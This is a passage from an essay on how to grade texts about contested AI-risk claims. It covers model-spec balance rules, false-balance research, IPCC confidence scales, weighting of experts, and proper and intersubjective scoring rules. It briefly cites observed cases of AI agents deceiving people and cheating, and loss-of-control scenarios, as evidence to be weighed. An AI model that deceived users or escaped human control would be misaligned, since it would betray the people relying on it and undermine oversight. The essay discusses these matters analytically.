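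A careful writer could cite either 68% or 50% from the same paper. In their abstract, Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves. Later they report that 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release such systems. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, six gave mixed answers, and four expected a public release. The two counts may measure slightly different things, but a reader who saw only one would not know that. Claude sorted the answers behind the second count into categories, and Field and colleagues did not measure how well two human coders would have agreed on the themes.

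The date of the interviews also matters. In 22 of them, participants discussed what they expected to see on the way to automated research or what would change their minds. One professor gave the example of an AI system that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Anyone who cites these interviews as current opinion assumes that nothing like this has happened since.

### What AI companies tell their models

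AI companies have to decide how their models should handle contested questions, and their rules rely heavily on attribution and balance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, introduces a version of the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, built around five values. One is honesty, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is human agency, which includes helping people understand and choose for themselves.

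Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec were more specific about disputes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists their rules in an earlier review, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, including "Assume an objective point of view", which users can override. Under the February 2025 text of that rule, the model was to explain how much support each view has and give it attention accordingly, which is close to Wikipedia's due weight policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

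OpenAI has also turned its principles into a rubric, though for politics rather than AI risk. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic approached from five political angles. A version of GPT-5 grades the responses from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) and looks for five faults. Two of them match the concerns of the second view:

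- *Personal political expression*: the model presents a political opinion as its own instead of attributing it to someone.
- *Asymmetric coverage*: the model favours one side where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference responses, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard, did not score zero. The rubric has no general method for deciding which viewpoints are legitimate, and much of the dispute about AI risk is over that question. A grader that treats extinction as science fiction will not penalize a response for leaving it out.

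Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) similarly tells the model to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", to remain factually accurate, and generally to avoid volunteering political opinions. Businesses that build on Claude can switch off the balanced treatment, for example to help people practise for a debate. The word "empirical" extends the rule beyond value judgements to disputed facts. The passage is about political and social topics, but its wording would fit many claims about AI risk.

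Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests this with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair asks for help on the same issue from opposite political sides, such as one essay on Democratic health policies and another on Republican ones. A model grader checks whether the two responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported, and separately whether they acknowledge opposing views.

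| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic scored its Claude 5.5 models, which are now old, at 99% for even-handedness.

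The gap between the two columns matters more here than the ranking. A model can be even-handed by writing two equally good one-sided essays, one for each user. This is reasonable when users ask for persuasive essays, but each user reads only one. The second view grades each text by itself, so an essay arguing that AI is harmless earns no credit for the model's ability to argue the opposite equally well for someone else.

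Equal treatment can also conflict with due weight. If 95% of the relevant experts accept a claim and 5% reject it, two equally well-supported essays give the minority too much weight, but the test still rewards them. This may be sensible for party politics, where a company has good reason not to take sides, but it is a poor way to grade answers to empirical questions on which experts mostly agree. AI companies also have a commercial interest in how their models describe the dangers of AI, which is a reason for someone else to write the rubric on that topic.

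### Attribution as a way to avoid the question

Penalising writers for stating their own opinions, but not for reporting other people's, encourages them to disguise their own as reports. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an Ars Technica article, criticises OpenAI for never defining bias and for mainly trying to stop certain behaviours, such as ChatGPT acting as if it had political opinions. A model could reduce that behaviour by putting "critics argue" before an opinion it would otherwise state as its own, but its answer would be no better informed.

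A text can report expert opinion faithfully and still mislead readers about a settled claim. Cotra mentions public examples of AI agents lying and cheating. Given those examples, "Some researchers believe that AI agents can deceive people" is a true report of opinion, but it makes an observed behaviour sound like a theory. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors should not present uncontested facts as opinions. A rubric for the second view needs the same rule, so the grader still has to separate settled claims from contested ones, as under the first view.

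Many claims about AI risk fall between the two, because the evidence favours one answer without settling the matter. A writer who says that 60% of a group answered yes and 40% answered no has reported the group's opinion faithfully. But the reader still doesn't know whether the 60% have looked at better evidence. Experiments on false balance suggest that the reader may also give the 40% too much credit.

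Supporters of this view can reply that a faithful report must include the experts' reasons. The International AI Safety Report is probably the most ambitious attempt to do so. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its chapter on loss of control describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, but gives no probability for them. It reports that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe.

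They then break the dispute into narrower questions about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and whether people will deploy them where they could do serious damage. This is more useful than a median because two experts who both reject the scenario may do so for different reasons. One may doubt that AI will become capable enough, while the other may expect developers to keep it under control. New evidence about AI's abilities should change the first expert's mind more than the second's.

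"Some experts" and "others" would still fail Wikipedia's test, because a reader can't tell how large either group is. The authors may have had little choice, since good counts are scarce and a document that so many governments support needs wording they can all accept. But the wording is so vague that it would have been accurate ten years ago and may well be accurate ten years from now, even if the evidence changes a lot in between. A grader who checked only whether it reported expert opinion faithfully would give it the same mark each time.

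## Third view: grade against the weight of evidence and expertise

On the third view, a grader should work out which side of a dispute has better support, and mark down a text that claims more or less than that support warrants. A text that said "Some experts think so and others don't" would lose points if the evidence clearly favoured one group.

Experts can disagree about a claim even when the evidence is lopsided. Suppose nine careful experiments point one way and one weak experiment points the other. A text that says only that researchers disagree leaves out the most useful information, which is that the evidence strongly favors one side. Few readers have the time or training to go through ten experiments, so if the writer doesn't weigh them, most readers have to guess. Supporters can also cite evidence that giving two sides equal treatment misleads readers.

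### What two-sided coverage does to readers

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, studied how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 news articles and took about every sixth one, for a sample of 636. Of these, 340 discussed whether people were contributing to the warming:

| How the article presented the question | Share |
|---|---|
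| Only the case that people contribute | 5.9% |
| Both sides, with more emphasis on the human contribution | 35.3% |
| Both sides, with roughly equal attention | 52.6% |
| Both sides, with more emphasis on doubt | 6.2% |

The scientific view came mainly from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. By that standard, the articles in the second row came closest to the science, but most articles made scientists look evenly split.

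The gap between the newspapers and the science was not statistically significant in 1988 or 1989, but it was in every year from 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. The results for those first two years may partly reflect small samples. Still, an article that treated both sides equally could have been fair in 1988 and misleading a few years later, so a grader needs to know when it was written.

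Inkstain's blog post *boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the newspapers had a problem but criticises Boykoff and Boykoff's paper for confusing scientific findings with judgements about what people ought to do. Boykoff and Boykoff also counted how newspapers covered proposals for action, and they treated the need for "mandatory and immediate action" as part of the scientific consensus. A grader could easily make the same mistake with AI. A grader can weigh the evidence that AI agents deceive people, but that evidence alone can't show whether governments should halt AI development.

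Boykoff and Boykoff counted articles and did not test readers. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, ran experiments on about 1,200 Americans whom he recruited online. In one, he used statements that the University of Chicago had put to a panel of leading economists:

| Statement, in brief | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
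| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Each participant saw one statement with its exact percentages, and some also read a short comment from one economist on each side. On the first two statements, people who read the comments saw much less agreement among the economists than people who saw only the percentages, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the last two statements, the comments made little difference.

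Koehler found a similar effect with film reviews. Participants estimated a film's overall score from a count of its good, mixed and bad reviews, and some also saw excerpts from the best and the worst review. The excerpts made them worse at telling widely praised films from mediocre ones. The effect was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in three versions of the study, and it was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt first, which made them read it.

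These results are a problem for the second view, because a text can report the split among experts exactly and still mislead readers by quoting one expert from each side. They also suggest that reporting the weight of evidence only partly fixes this. NPR, the American public radio network, tells its journalists that if the evidence "weighs heavily on one side, we acknowledge it". But Koehler's participants saw the exact split among experts, and the comments still influenced them.

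But the distortion appeared where the economists mostly agreed. Expert opinion on the chance of an AI catastrophe looks more like the economists' split over the minimum wage than their agreement on the carbon tax, so quoting both sides probably does little harm there. The danger is greater for narrower claims about AI on which most experts agree, and a grader needs a way to identify those claims.

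### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC has such a method. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) describes one scale for confidence and another for likelihood.

A team of authors first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they choose a level of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this, but confidence should increase with more evidence and agreement. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the two ratings and assign no level of confidence. They must also explain their reasoning in the chapter so that readers can trace it.

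The likelihood scale ties words to probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence is how well founded a finding is, and likelihood is how probable an outcome is. For example, we can have very high confidence that a fair die is unlikely to land on six. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to give a likelihood for an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

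For the claim "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100", the evidence consists mostly of theory, experiments on today's much weaker systems, and loose historical analogies, so a grader would probably call it limited. Agreement among experts is low. The rating is therefore "limited evidence, low agreement", with no confidence level or likelihood term. A text would lose points for calling the catastrophe very likely, very unlikely, or about as likely as not.

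Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to rate a cause separately from its effect, particularly when the effect would be severe. A grader could split the claim in the same way, rating "developers will build AI systems that can outmanoeuvre people" separately from "if they do, people will lose control of them". Someone might be much more confident in the second claim than in the first.

Other claims would get a high rating, such as the claim that AI agents sometimes deceive people. Where the evidence is overwhelming, IPCC authors can state a finding without a qualifier.

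The likelihood terms are too coarse for much of the dispute about AI. The worried group's median of 20% counts as "unlikely". The sceptics' median of 0.12% counts as both "unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely", because the ranges overlap. The sentence "An AI catastrophe is unlikely" is therefore consistent with both estimates, though one is more than 160 times the other.

Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, reports criticism that IPCC authors applied the framework inconsistently in their fifth assessment and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. Graders of AI risk would probably do no better without training. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so graders could at least borrow the IPCC's precaution of having each team member write down a rating before discussion.

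### How an outsider can choose between experts

The IPCC's authors are specialists in what they assess. A grader often isn't, and has to decide which specialists to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied this problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree. All five are harder to use on AI risk than on most subjects:

| Evidence | Difficulty with AI risk |
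|---|---|
| Whether one expert can answer the other's arguments | Both camps have had years to prepare replies |
| How many other experts agree | Many of them learned from the same few people |
| Credentials and the opinions of other experts about them | Yoshua Bengio, who fears catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who dismisses the fear, shared computing's highest prize |
| Interests and biases | AI companies sell the technology, and safety groups raise money by warning about it |
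| Track record | Nobody has a record of forecasting extinction |

An expert's interests can matter a lot. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded papers reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But when both experts have something to gain, a novice can't use their interests to decide whom to believe.

Goldman's most useful point for a grader is about counting heads. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim H. Their joint belief supports H by this ratio:

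[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

If Y copies X, Y agrees whether or not H is true, so the second bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The bracket is still 1 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false.

For example, suppose each expert is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. A grader who starts at even odds should move to 2 to 1 after hearing from one expert who believes the claim, and to 8 to 1 after hearing from three who reached that view independently. If seven experts disagree but all follow one leader, they count as one expert and halve the odds to 4 to 1, which still favor the claim.

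In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he disputes the principle behind Goldman's argument and says Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic above holds if the grader knows how independent the experts are, which is hard to determine.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks it is too hard for a novice to judge whether scientists rely on each other too much. Scientists rely on each other all the time and usually should, so recognizing when they go too far takes detailed knowledge of the field. People who deny climate change often accuse climate scientists of groupthink, and a novice can't easily tell whether the accusation is fair. Levy adds that a well-prepared debater will beat an expert who debates badly.

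He concludes that Goldman's criteria help us extend trust from sources we already rely on to new ones, but don't help someone who starts out trusting the wrong people. This is a serious problem for model graders. A model that has learned mostly from worried researchers could apply all five criteria correctly and still end up trusting them.

### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a way to weight experts without judging their arguments or motives. In his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, he has them answer test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

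If an expert's ranges are right, the answers to 20 questions should divide up roughly as in the first row:

| | Below the low number | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Expert B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The true value fell outside Expert B's range 12 times out of 20, when two would have been normal. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the expert's ranges were right. In this invented example, the score is about 0.97 for Expert A and about 0.000001 for Expert B.

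A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise avoid surprises by making every range very wide. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a set threshold. Expert B would have almost no influence on the final answer, however famous or confident.

Risk analysts have used the method for volcanoes and nuclear accidents. For AI, they could ask experts about the computing power behind recent models or the results of unpublished tests. The weights would reflect how well each expert judges those quantities, but skill at estimating a test score may not carry over to estimating the chance of a catastrophe. If worried and sceptical experts did equally well on the test questions, they would get equal weights and the grader would still have to combine their answers.

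### One expert view from two numbers

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one number. The two medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's study, 20% and 0.12%, show how much depends on the method. The plain average is

(20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2 = 10.06%, or about 10.1%.

Another common method is to average the logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. Their natural logarithms are −1.39 and −6.72, which average −4.06. Turning that back into a probability gives about 1.7%.

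The two methods also respond differently to changes:

| | Plain average | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Worried group gets three quarters of the weight | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| Sceptics get three quarters of the weight | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| Equal weights, but the sceptics say 0.0012% | 10.0% | 0.17% |

In the last row, the sceptics' estimate is a hundred times smaller. The plain average barely changes, because 0.12% was already tiny compared with 20%, but the other method's result falls to a tenth of what it was. Someone would prefer the plain average if they wanted a high number and the other method if they wanted a low one.

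Both methods are defensible. The plain average is correct if one group has the right probability and we think each is equally likely to be that group. Averaging log odds handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose a discovery doubles everyone's odds of a catastrophe. With log odds, we get the same result whether we update the two estimates before pooling them or update the pooled estimate afterwards. With the plain average, updating first gives 16.8% and updating afterwards gives 18.3%.

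No fact about AI shows which of these arguments is right. Yet a grader using the first method would accept "Experts put the risk at about one in ten" and reject "about one in sixty", while a grader using the second would do the opposite. I would have both graders reject both sentences, because neither group gave either number.

 A rubric that allows pooled numbers should at least make writers name the method.

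### Grading in a field with an assessment body

*CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on climate change, comes close to putting the third view into practice. It uses real questions from the logs of a climate chatbot. Six senior academics, five of them climate scientists with leading roles in IPCC or US national assessments, chose the questions and sorted them by difficulty. They labelled 29% "Open", meaning that researchers actively debate the answer, and most factual quizzes would have excluded those questions.

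Each question has its own rubric. Forty younger climate researchers and 17 people who run public climate workshops prepared answers with the help of an AI model, then compared the answers in pairs and explained their preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the rubrics from those comparisons, and the senior academics corrected them. The academics were impressed by the drafts but found some overconfident, which Huebscher and colleagues link to the large share of positive findings in published research.

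An answer gets the top accuracy mark only if everything in it fits "current, mainstream scientific understanding". Other parts of the rubric require an answer to convey uncertainty and mention significant rival views. An answer can therefore discuss dissent and still get full marks, as long as it makes clear where most scientists stand.

Even here, the choice of experts affected the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as grader, ranked GPT-5 first, with a chess-style rating of 1150. The younger researchers ranked it last of the five systems they judged, at 906. The senior academics then reviewed 72 of the comparisons on which Gemini and the younger researchers had disagreed, and ranked GPT-5 second, at 1040. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the younger researchers had grown used to Gemini's style while preparing answers. That is plausible, but the senior academics' ranking is weak evidence because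 their ratings had a margin of error of more than 100 points.

The tests also showed that, with the question-specific rubrics, the model grader often gave high scores to claims that matched the rubric but had no valid reference. This problem would matter more for AI risk, because if a rubric leaned towards one camp, such a grader would reward texts for agreeing with that camp.

Climate graders can draw on the IPCC, which has spent decades rating evidence in public. It invited experts worldwide to review a draft of its next report on climate science between August and October 2026, in the first of several review rounds (IPCC, 2026). The closest thing in AI is the International AI Safety Report, but its chapter on loss of control describes the disagreement without indicating which side has better support. Someone writing a rubric for AI risk has no agreed rating to copy and would have to pick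 the equivalent of the six senior academics, with no obvious way to do it.

A new assessment body would not solve this by itself. The IPCC can express high confidence in many findings because scientists have long temperature records and well-tested physics. An AI panel that applied the same scales honestly would have to write "limited evidence, low agreement" beside many of the claims people care about most. It could still help with narrower questions, such as how often models deceive their users in tests.

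### Minorities that turn out to be right

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. Most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century, partly because nobody could identify a force strong enough to move continents. Evidence from the ocean floor convinced them in the 1960s. A grader in 1930 who followed the weight of expert opinion would have marked down the true claim that the continents move.

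Supporters of the third view can answer that a grade measures how well the evidence available at the time supports a claim. Wegener had matching fossils and rock formations on both sides of the Atlantic, so a fair rating in 1930 might have been "medium evidence, low agreement" rather than "false". A writer who defended his theory and admitted that most geologists rejected it could have earned full marks. We also remember Wegener because he was right, and have forgotten most of the people whose unpopular theories were wrong. Goldman's point about independence also lets a small group with its own evidence outweigh a large group that follows a few leaders.

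This answer works only if graders keep evidence and agreement separate. Counting experts is much easier than assessing what they know, so a hurried grader will tend to treat an unpopular claim as a badly supported one. Geologists in 1930 could still read Wegener's books, but if developers train models on such grades, the models may stop presenting minority views, and fewer people would then come across the ones that deserve another look.

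It isn't obvious who holds the minority view on AI risk, and the answer has changed over time. Twenty years ago, few computer scientists wrote about AI causing a catastrophe, and a grader who followed them would have given the idea a low grade. Today the International AI Safety Report has a chapter on losing control of AI. A grader who followed expert opinion throughout would have become much more favourable to the idea without learning whether it was true.

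## Fourth view: score probabilities by what happens

On this view, a writer states a contested forecast as a probability with a deadline, and the grader scores it against the outcome when the deadline arrives, so the grader doesn't have to follow expert opinion. For example, the writer would replace "AI could well cause a catastrophe this century" with "There is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100."

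A researcher worried about AI and a sceptic can both accept this arrangement in advance without trusting each other's sources or credentials, because each expects to score better on average.

Requiring probabilities also makes it harder for writers to bluff. The first view didn't penalize an article for saying that AI will wipe out humanity by 2050. Under this view, that claim counts as a probability of 100%, and the writer gets the worst possible score if people are still alive in 2051. "AI poses no danger" counts as 0% and gets the worst score if the catastrophe happens. A writer who says only that experts disagree has to add a number. One forecast is little evidence of a writer's calibration, but a few hundred are enough for readers to check it.

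### Why honesty pays

The score has to give writers a reason to state their *credence*, the degree of belief they really hold. A *proper scoring rule* is one that gives a forecaster the best score, on average, for doing so. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950. Let *y* be the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*y* − *o*)²

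A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The other common rule is

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

where 0 is again perfect, but there is no upper limit. Someone who calls an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens.

The proof that honesty is best under the Brier score is short. Suppose a forecaster's credence is *p* and they state *y*. They expect the event with probability *p*, so their expected score is

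*p*(1 − *y*)² + (1 − *p*)*y*² = (*y* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster can't change the last term. The term before it is never negative and equals zero only when *y* = *p*, so any other answer makes the expected score worse.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *y* and *o*, someone with a credence of 20% would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 20% and only 0.20 for saying 0%.

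Proper scoring rules can still rank forecasters differently. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the true probability is 70%, one forecaster says 79% and another says 60%. On average, the first does better under the Brier score, while the second does slightly better under the logarithmic score.

This matters more for small risks. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1%. On average, a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score 0.0081 worse than a forecast of 1%, while a forecast of 0.01% does only about 0.0001 worse. The 0.01% forecast is wrong by a factor of 100 and the 10% forecast by a factor of 10, yet the penalty for the 10% forecast is more than 80 times as large. Under the logarithmic score, it is only about twice as large. A rubric that used the Brier score would therefore be very lenient towards people who underestimate small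 risks.

Writers could also improve their averages by choosing easy questions. As Witkowski and colleagues point out, even a perfect forecaster expects a worse Brier score on an event with a 50% chance than on one with a 10% chance. Graders should compare averages only between people who answered the same questions.

### What 2100 would tell us

The worried group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% would get these scores:

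| Stated chance | Brier, if catastrophe | Brier, if none | Logarithmic, if catastrophe | Logarithmic, if none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.12% | 0.998 | 0.0000014 | 6.73 | 0.0012 |

If no catastrophe happens, the sceptics win under both rules. But the worried group also thought this was the likelier outcome and gave it a probability of 80%. The sceptics gave it 99.88%. The evidence therefore favours the sceptics' estimate by

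0.9988 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.25 to 1.

Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally credible would, after waiting 75 years, be about 56% confident in the lower one. By comparison, if a coin is either fair or two-headed, a single toss that lands heads favours the two-headed coin by 2 to 1.

A catastrophe would favour the worried group's estimate by 0.2 ÷ 0.0012, or about 167 to 1. But if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to calculate the score. This also undermines the proof of honesty, which assumes that forecasters care about their score under both outcomes. A forecaster who cares only about scores they live to see should ignore the case where humanity dies out. Their expected penalty is then (1 − *p*)*y*², which they minimise by reporting *y* = 0, whatever they believe.

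More questions would help. If the two groups gave probabilities of 20% and 0.12% to each of 14 unrelated events and none of them happened, the evidence would favour the sceptics by about 22 to 1. But the question about 2100 will produce only one outcome, so supporters of this view need questions that resolve sooner or a substitute for the outcome.

### Questions that resolve sooner

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), accept that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They acknowledge that better methods might improve only forecasts that look one to five years ahead, but think even that could save a huge number of lives.

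One approach is to find short-run events that would change people's minds about the long run. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to develop questions of this kind about AI, using a method it calls conditional trees. The idea is to ask how likely a catastrophe would be if some earlier event happened, and how likely if it didn't. In this invented example, the event is an AI system running outside anyone's control for six months before the end of 2030:

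| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the early event | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 35% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 10% | 0.07% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% |

The last row follows from the others. For the worried forecaster, it is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%.

If the event happens, the evidence favours the worried forecaster's 40% over the sceptic's 5% by 8 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic's estimate by 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.6 to 1. Either result is stronger evidence than an uneventful 2100 would be, and we would have it 70 years earlier.

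But the result shows only who judged the early event better. It doesn't grade the second and third rows, which connect that event to a catastrophe. A sceptic who was wrong about 2030 could still be right that people would regain control. The choice of questions can also favour conformity. If the people who propose the questions share a theory of how AI goes wrong, forecasters who accept that theory will find them easier, and someone who expects a different kind of disaster may never get a question about it.

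*Conditional forecasts* are useful for policy because they can compare two courses of action, such as pausing AI development and not pausing it. The grader scores the forecast whose condition comes true and discards the other. This method assumes that forecasters take both questions seriously, but someone who is sure there will be no pause can repeat the popular view of what a pause would do, knowing that nobody will score it.

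The difference between the two forecasts can also mislead. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster may rightly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they think masks save lives.

The same thing could happen with a pause on AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance of alarming signs, and that a pause halves the risk whether they appear or not:

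| | Chance of a pause | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming signs | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| No alarming signs | 20% | 2% | 1% |

A forecaster who accepts these numbers should put the risk at 8.2% if there is a pause and 5.6% if there isn't. A reader who mistook this difference for the effect of a pause would conclude that pausing raises the risk.

Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. But we can observe at most one of the two outcomes, with the policy or without it, so we can't observe the difference between them.

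### Scoring against other people's answers

The remaining substitutes don't need the event to happen. They use *intersubjective resolution*, which means scoring an answer against what other people say.

**Proxy scoring.** Witkowski and colleagues replace the outcome with an estimate of its probability, which they call a proxy. In the form used above, the penalty is (*y* − proxy)², so a forecaster does best by reporting the average value they expect the proxy to take. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting honestly if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average, even if it is off on individual questions.

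Their proxy is the average of all the forecasts on a question, pushed further from 50%:

proxy = *m*² ÷ (*m*² + (1 − *m*)²)

where *m* is the average. They tested it on 5,728 forecasts of geopolitical events by 426 people. The proxy scores predicted who would be accurate on other questions almost as well as scores based on the real outcomes.

AI risk is a much harder case for this method. If the proxy is the plain average of the two groups' estimates, 10.06%, the groups tie because both are equally far from it. The formula above turns 10.06% into about 1.2%, which gives the worried group a penalty of 0.035 and the sceptics one of 0.0001. The sceptics then win easily because the calculation changed, without any new evidence from events.

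The method rewards conformity whenever forecasters can guess the proxy. A forecaster with good private reasons to disagree with the crowd scores better by reporting the crowd's probability. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy made from the forecasts themselves will be slightly biased, and that dishonest strategies can be stable if forecasters are paid according to their scores against it.

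In **reciprocal scoring**, Karger and colleagues divide forecasters with strong records into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully and report what they find, each person's best prediction of that median is their own best forecast on the question.

To test this, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast things like COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. Some could win a bonus for being close to the real outcomes, some for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and some by lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. On a second measure, which used people's full ranges of estimates, reciprocal scoring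 did slightly worse than scoring by outcomes. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder. But the questions were about the next few weeks, and the participants had little reason to think that the panel was biased.

Forecasters scored this way can also settle on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and who win only if their answers match. Whether all three say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. Adding one forecaster who is known to work hard rules out the answers that took little effort, as long as everyone believes that hard work leads to the same number, but on AI risk it has led to both 20% and 0.12%.

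In their mathematical model, conformity arises because forecasters care partly about being right and partly about matching the others. Suppose a forecaster's credence is 20% but they expect the other group to say 1%. If they care equally about both aims, their best answer is 10.5%. If they care nine times as much about matching, it is 2.9%. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records have little reason to expect bias from each other. That is reasonable for elections and pandemics, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinction.

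**Bayesian truth serum.** Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed this method in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how common each answer will be. They earn points for the accuracy of the prediction, plus this amount for the answer itself:

ln(actual share giving that answer ÷ predicted share)

Suppose people are asked whether the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 10%. On average, they predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. A yes earns ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.41 points, and a no earns ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or about −0.13. The minority answer scores higher because it is more common than people predicted.

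This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will expect yes to be more common than other people predict, and so will expect a truthful yes to score better. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports an experiment in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items didn't exist. The method penalised people who claimed to know the invented items, and paying participants by their scores made them more truthful.

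Prelec's method protects minorities better than the other two, but it assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs about how opinion divides. It also stops working if everyone has already seen a survey of the group's opinions, because then no answer is surprisingly common. A faction could cheat by agreeing to answer yes and to predict that few others will. And because the method rewards sincere answers whether or not they're correct, it can't expose a mistake that everyone sincerely shares.

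### How good AI forecasters have become

AI systems are now another possible substitute. They make forecasts in minutes, and by late 2026 the best were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the next few months.

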